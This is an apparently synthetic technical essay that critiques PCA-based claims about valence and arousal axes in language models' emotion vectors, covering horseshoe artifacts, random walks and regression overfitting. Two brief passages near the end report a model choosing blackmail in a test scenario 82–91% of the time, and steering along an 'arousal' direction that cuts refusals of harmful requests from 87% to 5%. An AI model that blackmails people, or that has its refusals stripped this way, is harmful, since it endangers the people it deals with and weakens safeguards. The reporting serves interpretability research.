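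De Leeuw (2008) shows in *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling* that the U shape doesn't depend on the approximation. If similarity decays exponentially with distance, the scores on PC1 are exactly antisymmetric about the middle of the line and change sign once, while those on PC2 are exactly symmetric. De Leeuw also recounts that the statistician M. O. Hill proposed a method for straightening such arches, which he regarded as mathematical artifacts that waste a dimension.

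Novembre and Stephens found an arch in genetic marker data from greenish warblers, birds that live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau. The populations at the two ends of the ring meet in Siberia but don't interbreed, so genetically the ring is a line. PC1 followed the birds' position along this line, and PC2 followed their distance from its middle.

### One gradient, two components

The same thing could happen with emotion words. Suppose a network has four units that switch on one after another as words become more pleasant, and that it represents nothing else about the words:

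| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horrified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.97 | 0.44 |
| worried | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| indifferent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.54 |
| pleased | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| ecstatic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

PC1 accounts for 65% of the variance and orders the words by pleasantness. PC2 accounts for 18% and separates "horrified" and "ecstatic" from "indifferent". If people rated the arousal of the five words as 5, 3, 1, 3 and 5, PC2 would correlate with their ratings at 0.99. A researcher would have good reason to name it arousal or intensity, although the units respond only to pleasantness.

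The arch appears because each step from "horrified" to "ecstatic" switches on a different unit, which bends the path in a new direction. If each step had instead increased the same unit, the five words would lie on a straight line and PC1 would explain all the variance. A single gradient therefore produces an arch only if the network uses different directions for different parts of the scale.

Votes in a legislature have the same structure as this table if every bill divides the members at some point on a line from left to right. In *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives using multidimensional scaling, which draws a map from the distances between items. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA on the votes gave a similar picture. They attribute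 the horseshoes to the distances being informative only for members who vote alike. EMBL's *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* demonstrates this with points on a line. Multidimensional scaling recovers the line from the true distances but bends it into a horseshoe when the long distances are understated.

### Random walks and trained networks

A random walk also produces an arch. At each step, a point moves from its current position in a random direction:

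xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly at right angles to each other, like the units that switch on in the table above. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that the components of a long walk of this kind are cosines, and that component k holds a share of the variance equal to

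6 / (π²k²)

PC1 therefore explains 61% of the variance and PC2 15%, however many more dimensions the space has. The walk seems to move steadily from one place to another along PC1 and to go out and come back along PC2, although it has no destination.

Researchers often plot the training of a neural network by running PCA on its weights. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did this for ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The curves from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was that PC1 held more variance than in a random walk, a sign that the weights were also drifting in a consistent direction. Because a random walk produces similar curves, a turning point in a smooth curve is no evidence that anything changed at that point. The resemblance doesn't mean that training is aimless, since the network learned to classify 71%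 of its test images correctly.

The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* applies the warning to activations. In a language model, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so the activations form a path from layer to layer. The post reports that people have interpreted plots of such paths as two behaviours, one that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers, but a random walk gives the same picture. A commenter cautions against dismissing every such curve, because when a system develops in stages, the turning point of PC2 tends to fall at the midpoint of its development.

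Smoothness does not explain some components. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) examines networks trained on the properties of atomic nuclei, which represent each number of protons as a point. The first two components of these points include a split between even and odd numbers. In smooth data, the slowest waves come first. A value that alternates from one number to the next is the fastest wave possible, so smoothness cannot explain the split.

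The usual tests for the number of components do little to rule out components that come only from smoothness. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, studied economic-style data in which many series wander over time without sharing any factor. A few components explained nearly all the variation, and they passed standard criteria for counting factors. Shuffling each column separately would not solve the problem either, because it also destroys the smoothness. The top components of a pure random walk would therefore explain much more variation than those of its shuffled copies. A fair comparison needs random data that are as smooth as the real data.

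### Phantom oscillations in the brain

Neuroscientists run PCA on recordings of many neurons over time, and brain activity is usually smooth. In 2023 Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA on smooth data can produce "phantom oscillations", wave-like components that appear even when the underlying activity does not oscillate. Dyer and Kording's commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), points out that very different data sets can therefore have similar components, which makes it hard to give a component a specific meaning.

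Small differences in timing can also create them. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but with slightly different delays because researchers recorded them in different sessions. If neuron i has strength aᵢ and a time shift τᵢ, its response is approximately

yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

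Here z′ is the slope of the signal, which is positive while the signal rises and negative while it falls. PCA finds one component shaped like the signal and another shaped like its slope. The second component reflects only the delays, but a researcher could mistake it for a separate process in the brain.

Researchers can test for this by removing the relationship they want to name while keeping the data smooth. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* reanalyses recordings in which the components traced rotating curves. Shuffling the experimental conditions separately for each neuron did not remove the rotation, so the rotation did not depend on how the neurons' responses to particular conditions were coordinated.

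### Testing a component called arousal

Emotion words have no position in space or time, but they may still lie along a curve in activation space that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. If they do, PC2 could separate extreme words from neutral ones and correlate with arousal ratings, as in the five-word table. The words at the ends of the component give a first indication of whether this has happened. A pure arch puts neutral words at one end and both very pleasant and very unpleasant words at the other. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the component that Sofroniew and colleagues named arousal has serene words at one end, which are pleasant rather than neutral. This counts against a pure arch, but the component could still reflect both an arch and arousal.

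A simple regression can separate the two parts. For each word i, predict the PC2 score from the square of the PC1 score:

PC2ᵢ = a + b × PC1ᵢ² + eᵢ

The remainder e is the part of PC2 that the arch cannot explain, and the researcher then correlates it with the arousal ratings. In the five-word table, e is zero for every word because the quadratic fits exactly. With real words, it is better to include PC1 itself as a second predictor, so that the parabola's lowest point need not be at zero. Studies that look for genes linked to a trait use early components to control for ancestry, and Novembre and Stephens similarly suggest adding the squares of those components.

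Without the extra predictor, the correlation that remains is

r = (r₂ₐ − r₂q × rₐq) / √(1 − r₂q²)

where r₂ₐ is the correlation of PC2 with arousal, r₂q that of PC2 with PC1², and rₐq that of arousal with PC1². Hollowell found r₂ₐ = 0.67 for Gemma. The other two values below are invented to show how differently the test could turn out:

| PC2 with PC1² | Arousal with PC1² | PC2 with arousal, before | After removing the arch |
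|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

In the first row, PC2 carries information about arousal that the arch does not explain, while in the second, almost all of PC2's correlation with arousal comes from the arch. With only Hollowell's 45 rated words, the 95% interval for a remaining correlation of 0.45 is roughly 0.2 to 0.65.

A correlation that survives the test supports the name more strongly than its disappearance would count against it. People tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones, and Choi and Weber found a V-shaped layout in language models, so removing PC1² would also remove some genuine arousal. Later layers could also use an arch to detect how extreme an emotion is, so the arch is not necessarily meaningless to the network.

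If arousal passes the test, the next component raises the same problem. In Novembre and Stephens's square habitat, which really had two dimensions, PC3 was a saddle, approximately the product of the two gradients. If the gradients were valence and arousal, PC3 would put "excited" and "gloomy" at one end and "serene" and "furious" at the other. Before naming such a component, a researcher should check how well PC1 × PC2 predicts it.

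## Valence and arousal in the emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The claim that a language model's emotion vectors vary mainly in valence and arousal comes largely from Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the result surprising, and they expected that even a simple embedding model might show similar structure. They described it as "a sanity check that the vectors encode meaningful emotional structure". Other researchers have since repeated the analysis on open models, and their results allow a closer test of whether the names "valence" and "arousal" fit.

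### From stories to components

Claude was asked to write 12 stories for each combination of one of the 171 emotion words and one of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's new fence. The stories could not use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so they had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts. Every emotion had the same topics, so averaging over them cancels most of the differences in subject matter.

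The researchers computed the emotion vectors from activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They used only activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Subtracting the mean over all the emotion words matters for steering but doesn't affect PCA, which centres the data anyway.

The next step can change the components. The researchers collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and found the principal components that explain half of the variance in them. If these directions are the columns of U, the cleaned emotion vector is

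v′ = v − UUᵀv

Cleaning removes variation found among neutral dialogues, which is assumed not to be specific to emotion. But the dialogues cover topics such as programming and factual questions, so cleaning may miss differences between pieces of fiction. In practice, the names "valence" and "arousal" depend little on this step. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, cleaning removed 18% of the variance but raised PC1's correlation with valence only from 0.68 to 0.72, and PC2's correlation with arousal only from 0.62 to 0.67.

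In Claude, PC2 accounts for 15% of the variance among the cleaned vectors, a little over half of PC1's share. The human ratings, which Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, cover 45 of the 171 words. On those 45 words, PC2 correlates with arousal at 0.66, while PC1 correlates with valence at 0.81.

### How firmly 45 words fix a name

The usual interval for a correlation r starts by converting it to

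z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With 45 words, the 95% interval is z ± 0.30. Converted back, the interval is 0.68 to 0.89 for PC1 and valence, and 0.45 to 0.80 for PC2 and arousal. The formula assumes that the words are independent, but many are near-synonyms. In Gemma, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger.

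Both correlations are clearly above zero, but this doesn't establish that valence and arousal are the best names. Positive and negative affect, the rival axes from the dispute over mood, lie at 45 degrees to valence and arousal. If valence and arousal are uncorrelated, an axis 45 degrees from valence correlates with it at 0.71. This value is inside the interval for PC1, so a component that matched positive affect perfectly could have produced a result like Claude's.

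To choose between the names, a researcher also needs PC1's correlation with arousal. If PC1 correlates with valence at v and with arousal at a, its correlation with positive affect is

(v + a) / √2

PC1's correlation with positive affect exceeds its correlation with valence (v) whenever its correlation with arousal (a) is greater than 0.41v. With v = 0.81, positive affect would be the better name if a were above 0.34, and negative affect, with its sign reversed, would be the better name if a were below −0.34. The valence correlation alone allows either, since a could be anywhere between −0.59 and 0.59.

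Hollowell reports that in Gemma, PC1 correlates with arousal at −0.13 and PC2 correlates with valence at −0.02. The last two rows below follow from these figures if valence and arousal are uncorrelated across the 45 words. That assumption is reasonable because when Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude rate the emotion words, its valence and arousal ratings correlated at only −0.02.

| Rating | PC1 in Gemma | PC2 in Gemma |
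|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Arousal | −0.13 | 0.67 |
| Positive affect | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Negative affect | −0.60 | 0.49 |

Valence and arousal are the better names in both columns. The case against naming PC1 positive affect is strong, but the case against negative affect is weaker. The 95% interval for PC1's correlation with arousal runs from −0.41 to 0.17, and negative affect would be the better name if the correlation were below −0.30.

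The words at the ends of PC1 also point slightly towards negative affect. In Gemma, the words at the unpleasant end are "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened", which describe highly activated states, rather than "gloomy" or "depressed". The unpleasant end in Claude also consists of fear and panic. The ban on emotion words in the stories may contribute to this. A writer who cannot use "afraid" will describe sweaty palms and a pounding heart, and Hollowell found that on ordinary text the vectors for fear words behave like "a single racing-heart detector". PC1 could therefore partly reflect how much bodily alarm the stories describe. Stories that convey emotion without mentioning the body would test this.

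Better ratings would also help. Claude's own ratings cover all 171 words and agree closely with the human ones on the 45 shared words (0.92 for valence and 0.90 for arousal). Using all 171 words would narrow the interval around a correlation of 0.81 to between 0.75 and 0.86, but a model's ratings are a poor independent check on its own activations. A newer collection of human ratings covers 161 of the words. Hollowell found that Gemma's PC2 correlates at 0.64 with the arousal ratings in that collection and at 0.50 with those in another.

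### Arousal moves between components

Sofroniew and colleagues note that arousal occupies a mix of PC2 and PC3, depending on the layer. Hollowell measured this in Gemma by comparing PC2 alone with the best weighted combination of PC2 and PC3:

| Layer (of 46) | PC2 alone | PC2 and PC3 combined | Angle between PC2 and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 55° |
| 31 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 27° |
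| 40 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 26° |

The angles are approximate and come from dividing the first correlation by the second, which gives the cosine of the angle within the plane of PC2 and PC3. Between layers 26 and 31, the combined correlation hardly changes while PC2 turns by nearly 30 degrees towards arousal. Much of the change is in how PCA places its axes, but a researcher who looked only at PC2 might conclude that the network starts to represent arousal between those layers. "Arousal lies in the plane of PC2 and PC3" is a more stable description than "PC2 is arousal".

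The choice of emotion words also affects whether a component matches arousal. Sun and colleagues used 27 emotions and found no single component that captured arousal in any of three models. Hollowell drew random subsets of 27 words from the list of 171, and in two out of three subsets arousal was no longer on PC2. The median correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated, even though the correlation of 0.67 on the full list is almost identical to Claude's.

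The arch effect is unlikely to explain PC2 in Gemma, because across the 171 words PC2 correlates at only 0.24 with how far a word's valence is from neutral.

Dominance, meaning how much in control a person feels, may be a stronger alternative explanation of PC2. Russell and Mehrabian collected ratings of it as a third dimension of human emotion. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, but anger usually comes with a greater sense of control. The high end of PC2 has angry and playful emotions in Claude, and "playful", "outraged" and "indignant" in Gemma. The most frightened words should be among the most activated, but they are not at that extreme. A mixture of arousal and dominance could produce this order. Neither study correlated its components with dominance, although the ratings exist.

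### Other models and other storytellers

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis on two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. They had each model write a set of stories and ran both sets through both models, which separates the effect of the storyteller from the effect of the reader.

| Model analysed | Author of the stories | PC1 and valence | PC2 and arousal |
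|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The last four rows are biased upward because each gives the best result from 31 or 40 layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, with stories by Apertus, PC1's correlation with valence peaks in the first half of the network, falls to near zero by layer 18 and recovers only to about 0.2. A researcher who chose a layer two-thirds of the way through, as Anthropic did, would have found no clear valence component.

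The overall arrangement of the emotion vectors stays similar through this collapse, so the vectors probably still contain information about valence, and PC1 has probably shifted to another direction of large variance. Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the valence directions at different layers and found that they often had little in common.

The correlation with arousal depends more on which model wrote the stories than on which model reads them. Both models show much stronger correlations with Gemma's stories, which van der Ben and colleagues suggest contain more cues about arousal. In Gemma 2 27B, the correlation is higher still with stories by Claude. Van der Ben and colleagues also used far fewer stories than Anthropic, 9 per emotion compared with 1,200, so random differences between stories leave about 11 times as much noise in their averages. That noise could hide a weaker component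 such as arousal while leaving valence visible.

An informal replication, *Gemotions*, studied a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B using 1,000 stories per emotion, written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. PC1 accounts for 32% to 39% of the variance at each of the 11 layers tested, and runs from "hysterical" and "terrified" to "optimistic" and "kind". PC2 runs from "serene", "peaceful" and "nostalgic" to "stubborn", "vindictive" and "obstinate". *Gemotions* calls PC2 a "disposition" axis and says it does not map cleanly onto arousal.

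The calm end of this component is much the same as in Claude and Gemma 2, where the researchers named the component "arousal". The other end differs, since a stubborn person isn't necessarily excited. "Disposition" is vague, but it may describe the words better than "arousal". The project doesn't report correlations with human ratings, so readers can't tell whether its PC2 is a different component or a similar one that its author interpreted differently.

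All these replications reused Anthropic's list of 171 words. They are good evidence that the pattern is not unique to Claude, but they don't show whether it depends on the choice of words, which can determine the directions of the axes.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) departs further from the original by testing models that also process images, but it uses only six emotions. In 14 of 21 sets of emotion vectors, PC1 correlates above 0.8 with at least one of two collections of valence ratings. PC2 correlates that strongly with arousal in only four sets. With six points, a correlation must reach 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and choosing the better of two collections makes a high correlation more likely, so the contrast between valence and arousal is more informative than any individual correlation.

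### What is already in the words

Hollowell also tested Anthropic's suspicion that a much simpler model would give a similar result. The test used the word embeddings instead of Gemma's activations at layer 31, so an average over a story reflects only which words the story contains.

| | Word embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1's share of the variance | 23% | 27% |
| PC2's share of the variance | 15% | 13% |
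| PC1 and valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| PC2 and arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The shares of variance in the embeddings, before the network has processed any text, are close to those at layer 31. Hollowell calls the match between Gemma's 26.7% and Claude's figure one of the strongest agreements in the replication, but the figure for the embeddings is nearly as close to Claude's. The agreement may be due more to the stories than to anything the two networks have in common.

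A component that explains more variance doesn't necessarily fit its name better. In layers 12 to 21, Gemma's PC1 explains 35% of the variance on average and has a correlation of 0.48 with valence. In layers 27 to 34, it explains only 27% but has a correlation of 0.74. Comparing layers therefore gives some information about the valence component, and more about the arousal component, which is less stable.

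In another of Hollowell's checks, on 831,703 tokens from documents outside the stories, pairs of emotion vectors with a high cosine also tended to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91 across all pairs. This check is weaker than it looks, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction must give nearly the same scores on any text. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation would be 1 whatever the vectors meant.

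### Nine stories and a brain signal

In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim about such a component. They wrote one short story for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, neutral, amusement, inspiration, joy and tenderness. They had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times, averaged another model's activations over each story's paraphrases, and ran PCA on the nine averages. PC1 explains 41% to 58% of the variance, depending on the model. They set its sign so that joy was positive and called it the "V-axis".

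Four of the nine categories are pleasant, four are unpleasant and one is neutral, so we should expect the largest difference among them to look like valence. Results on other texts are better evidence, and they show clearly that the V-axis carries information about sentiment. In the model Qwen3-4B, a positive film review scores higher on the axis than a negative one 83% of the time, although the researchers used no reviews to find it. The positive review scores higher only about half the time on random directions, or on an axis made from stories in which nonsense words replace the content words.

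Other directions carry much of the same information as the V-axis. When Radwan and colleagues removed the V-axis from the activations and trained a new classifier on what remained, the score fell only from 0.909 to 0.907. They also say the V-axis nearly matches a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled reviews, which they score at 0.837, but their appendix gives 0.951 for such a classifier.

The same method produced a working axis for each of 20 other concepts, including urgency, sarcasm and decisiveness. If a researcher writes nine stories that differ mainly in urgency, PC1 of their averages will usually separate urgent texts from others. The name then comes from the design of the stories, not from a discovery about the network's main axis. The axes were not very specific. Each separated its own concept's texts with an average score of 0.97, but it also separated other concepts' texts with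 an average of 0.83, after Radwan and colleagues chose the better sign. An arousal version of the method failed on every text benchmark they tried.

The brain data are scalp EEG recordings from 123 people watching 28 emotional video clips. Radwan and colleagues placed a written description of each clip on the V-axis and fitted a regression to predict those positions from the recordings. For clips left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual positions had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.07 for a random direction. The same recordings predicted viewers' own valence ratings with a correlation of 0.86.

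At the best electrode and frequency, however, the correlation depends on the clips of anger, amusement and tenderness. It is 0.87 for those nine clips, −0.02 for the other 19, and 0.48 for all 28. The other 19 include clips of joy, fear and sadness, and any signal of valence should separate joy from the other two. Radwan and colleagues describe the effect as a contrast between anger and warm positive emotions, which fits this electrode better than "valence" does. The regression uses 160 measurements, so its result does not necessarily depend on the same nine clips.

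They also examined 36 networks trained to recognise emotions from EEG. The more accurate a network was, the more closely the first component of its class averages matched the V-axis (correlation 0.885, p ≈ 10⁻¹²). They describe this as networks rediscovering the V-axis. But when they replaced the V-axis with 1,000 random directions, the correlations ranged from −0.95 to 0.95, and about one in 15 was at least as high as the original. The first p-value shows that the correlation is not zero, but the comparison with random directions gives only suggestive evidence that it is specific to valence (p = 0.066).

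### Steering with emotions is not steering with components

The strongest evidence that Claude uses its emotion representations comes from steering. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude pairs drawn from 64 activities, asked which it preferred, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered Claude by adding one of 35 emotion vectors to the activations on half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point gain raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 77%.

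These experiments used the vectors for individual emotions, not PC1 or PC2. Suppose that adding a small vector v changes Claude's preference by g·v, where g records how sensitive the preference is to each direction. If v has scores s₁, s₂ and so on along the components w₁, w₂ and so on, then

g·v = s₁(g·w₁) + s₂(g·w₂) + …

The effect of the "blissful" vector comes from all its components together, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of it comes from PC1. PC1 accounts for 26% of the variance, so on average about three-quarters of an emotion vector's squared length lies along other components.

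Indirect evidence suggests that valence matters. For each emotion, the researchers correlated the vector's activation on descriptions of activities with Claude's preference for those activities. These correlations themselves correlated at 0.76 with Claude's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. They also tended to be higher for calmer emotions, so the axis that best predicts preference may lie between valence and the calm end of negative affect. Regressing the 35 steering effects on the vectors' component scores would help locate this axis. Steering with equal strength along PC1, PC2 and the axes halfway between them would test it directly.

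*Gemotions* also steered with individual emotions in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. In 100 trials per condition, the model did so 86% of the time without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. Even the largest difference, between 82% and 91%, is not significant at the 5% level, although *Gemotions* presents these results as a demonstration of causal influence.

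Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a valence axis in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*. In two small Qwen2.5 models, they computed a valence direction as the average of four pleasant emotion vectors minus the average of four unpleasant ones. They steered the models with this direction and with 50 random directions of the same length, and measured how much each changed the preference for the answer "positive" over "negative". The original valence direction had less effect than the strongest random direction. They then removed the components of neutral text, as Anthropic had done. This step had barely changed the correlations with ratings in Gemma, but here it gave the valence direction a larger effect than any of the random ones.

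Khan and colleagues also removed the whole space spanned by their eight emotion vectors. On tweets, this lowered the two models' accuracy in judging sentiment by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than random removals of matched size did. On film reviews, the extra drops were 0.66 and 0.57 points, neither significant after correction for multiple tests. They conclude that their results do not establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism".

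## Regression onto ratings: valence and arousal directions fitted to scores

Arousal in Gemma 2 27B is spread over PC2 and PC3, so a researcher checking single components may miss it. Regression avoids this problem by finding the combination of components that best predicts the ratings. Sun and colleagues used regression to fit valence and arousal directions in three open models (Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen3). Their directions match the ratings much better than single components do, but some of that improvement would appear even if the ratings were random numbers.

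### Two axes from 27 emotions

Sun and colleagues used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that annotators labelled with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. They kept the comments with a single label and recorded the activation at each comment's last token. For each emotion, they averaged these activations and subtracted the average for neutral comments, which gave 27 emotion vectors per layer. They then asked the model to rate the 27 labels for valence and arousal, ran PCA on the vectors, and used ridge regression to predict the ratings from the component scores.

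The results for Llama, each from its best layer, were:

| | Best single component, 27 labels | Fitted direction, 27 labels | Fitted direction, 44,728 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Arousal | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

The first two columns give correlations with Llama's own ratings of the labels. The last gives correlations with people's ratings of English words.

Sun and colleagues also fitted the directions to human ratings of the 27 labels. The resulting valence directions had a cosine above 0.9 with those fitted to the models' own ratings, at every layer of all three models, so the source of the valence ratings made little difference. For arousal, the human ratings gave a closer fit than the models' own, with correlations of 0.95 in Llama and 0.83 and 0.87 in the two Qwen models.

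The method section does not give a value for k, the number of components, or describe setting aside any emotions for testing. As described, the correlations of 0.97 and 0.87 measure how well each direction fits the same ratings that Sun and colleagues used to find it. They also adjusted the two directions to make them perpendicular, so the right angle between them is not a finding either.

### Why a good fit is cheap

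Once centred, 27 ratings form a point in a space of 26 dimensions. The scores on p components span p of those dimensions, and least squares (regression without a penalty) projects the ratings onto them. A random point has, on average, an equal share of its squared length in each dimension, so the projection keeps p shares out of 26. For n ratings, the proportion of variance explained is on average

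expected R² = p / (n − 1)

When random ratings of 27 labels are regressed on ten components, the expected R² is 10/26, or 0.38, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62 between the fitted and actual ratings. The regression has enough free coefficients to fit noise, which is also why Horn and Knapp's random hypotheses did as well as Guilford's theory.

The usual correction for this effect is

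adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

The table shows how much Llama's correlation of 0.87 for arousal could depend on the number of components:

| Components | Average R² for random ratings | As a correlation | Correlation exceeded by 5% of random ratings | 0.87 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
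| 15 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.96 | nothing |

The arousal direction fits much better than chance if Sun and colleagues used ten components, but random ratings would typically have fitted as well if they used 20. Both comparisons assume least squares at one layer. The penalty in ridge regression lowers the fit expected by chance, while choosing the best of Llama's 32 layers raises it.

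With all 26 components, least squares fits any list of 27 numbers perfectly. For example, one direction in Llama's activations puts the 27 emotions in alphabetical order, and another orders them by name length.

The valence result doesn't depend on any of this. PC1 alone correlates with valence at 0.89, and PCA found it without using the ratings.

### Shuffled ratings, held-out emotions and control tasks

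Shuffling the ratings is the simplest way to measure how much of a fit comes from chance. A researcher reassigns the 27 ratings to the labels at random, repeats the whole analysis and records the best correlation. Repeating this a thousand times gives the distribution of best correlations when the ratings are unrelated to the emotions. Because each repetition reruns the whole analysis, this distribution accounts for the number of components, the penalty and the search over layers.

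Researchers can also test the direction by fitting it on 26 emotions, predicting the rating of the 27th, and repeating this for each emotion. Near-synonyms make this test too easy. If "annoyance" stays in the data when "anger" is left out, the prediction can succeed without any general valence direction, so it is better to leave out near-synonyms together. If the components are useless, the correlation between predictions and ratings is negative, because the best prediction for the missing emotion is then the average of the other ratings, which is slightly lower when the missing rating is high. This test therefore also needs shuffled ratings for comparison.

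In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a related check for probes, called a control task. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, then trained a probe to predict those labels, which it can only do by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that popular probes for parts of speech were often not selective, because they were flexible enough to do well on both tasks.

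Control tasks matter for emotion directions because researchers can easily hold out stories when only held-out emotions would test whether a direction follows valence. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 stories for each of 27 emotions, gives each story the valence rating of its emotion, and tests the direction on a random fifth of the stories. The 27,000 stories share only 27 ratings. Any direction that separates the emotions can reproduce those ratings on new stories, and it could do the same for ratings assigned to the emotions at random.

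### Arousal on new words

Sun and colleagues tested the fitted directions on 44,728 words from a lexicon of human ratings (the last column of their results), almost none of which are among the 27 labels. They ran each word through Llama on its own to get its position on the directions. The valence direction explains about half the variance in people's valence ratings (0.71² = 0.50), although it was fitted to only 27 numbers from the model itself. The arousal direction explains about 5% of the variance in arousal ratings. With so many words, any correlation above about 0.01 is significant, so the tiny p-value they report for arousal is little evidence that the direction is good.

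Sun and colleagues argue that the result is weak because arousal depends on context, which single words lack. This can be only part of the explanation. *The Nature of Word Associations in Sentence Contexts* describes a study that estimated ratings from word associations, the words people think of when they hear another word. The estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.91 for valence and 0.84 for arousal, so people's responses to isolated words contain plenty of information about arousal. The models also contain more information about arousal than the fitted direction captures. When Sun and colleagues prompted the three models to rate the words directly, the models' ratings correlated with people's arousal ratings at between 0.44 and 0.55.

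The gap may come from overfitting to 27 labels. It may also come from the change from whole comments to single words, which could shift the activations in ways unrelated to emotion. Fitting an arousal direction to half of the 44,728 words and testing it on the other half would help separate these explanations. If the new direction did much better, the activations would contain information about arousal, and the original direction would be the wrong one for measuring it.

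### Steering along the fitted axes

Sun and colleagues steered Llama along both directions on 130 neutral prompts and scored the text with a separate model that rates valence and arousal from 1 to 5. Adding the valence direction raised valence by 0.75, and subtracting it lowered valence by 0.73. Adding the arousal direction raised arousal by 0.50, but adding the valence direction raised it by 0.49. Sun and colleagues attribute this to ordinary language, in which very pleasant and very unpleasant texts are both more intense than neutral ones. That may be correct, but on this measure the arousal direction raises arousal no better than the valence direction does.

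Subtracting the arousal direction raised Llama's refusal rate on a set of harmless questions from 20% to 86%, and adding it lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Nine random directions changed refusal rates by no more than two or three percentage points. Some of the nine lay in the plane of valence and arousal. A random direction in that plane has an average absolute cosine of 0.64 with the arousal direction, so these directions should have had some of the same effect.

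The effects of individual emotion vectors are another reason to doubt the name "arousal". Excitement and anger are high-arousal emotions, so if arousal lowers refusal, their vectors should lower it too. At a strength where the arousal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%, the excitement vector raised them to 93.8% and the anger vector to 97.5%. The vectors for joy, fear, disgust and sadness also raised them. One likely reason is that each vector is a difference from neutral comments, so they all share whatever distinguishes emotional comments from neutral ones. PCA removes this shared part from the fitted directions by centring the data, but it remains in the individual vectors.

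Sun and colleagues propose that the arousal direction works by changing the probabilities of particular words, such as the "I" that begins most of Llama's refusals. If so, the direction may affect refusal without making the model's state more or less aroused.

### A circle or a V

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also used GoEmotions, but their method of comparing activations with human ratings leaves much less room for overfitting. They asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in each comment and kept the activations only for comments where the answer matched the annotators' label, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy on test data as the distance between them. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn these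 distances into a two-dimensional map.

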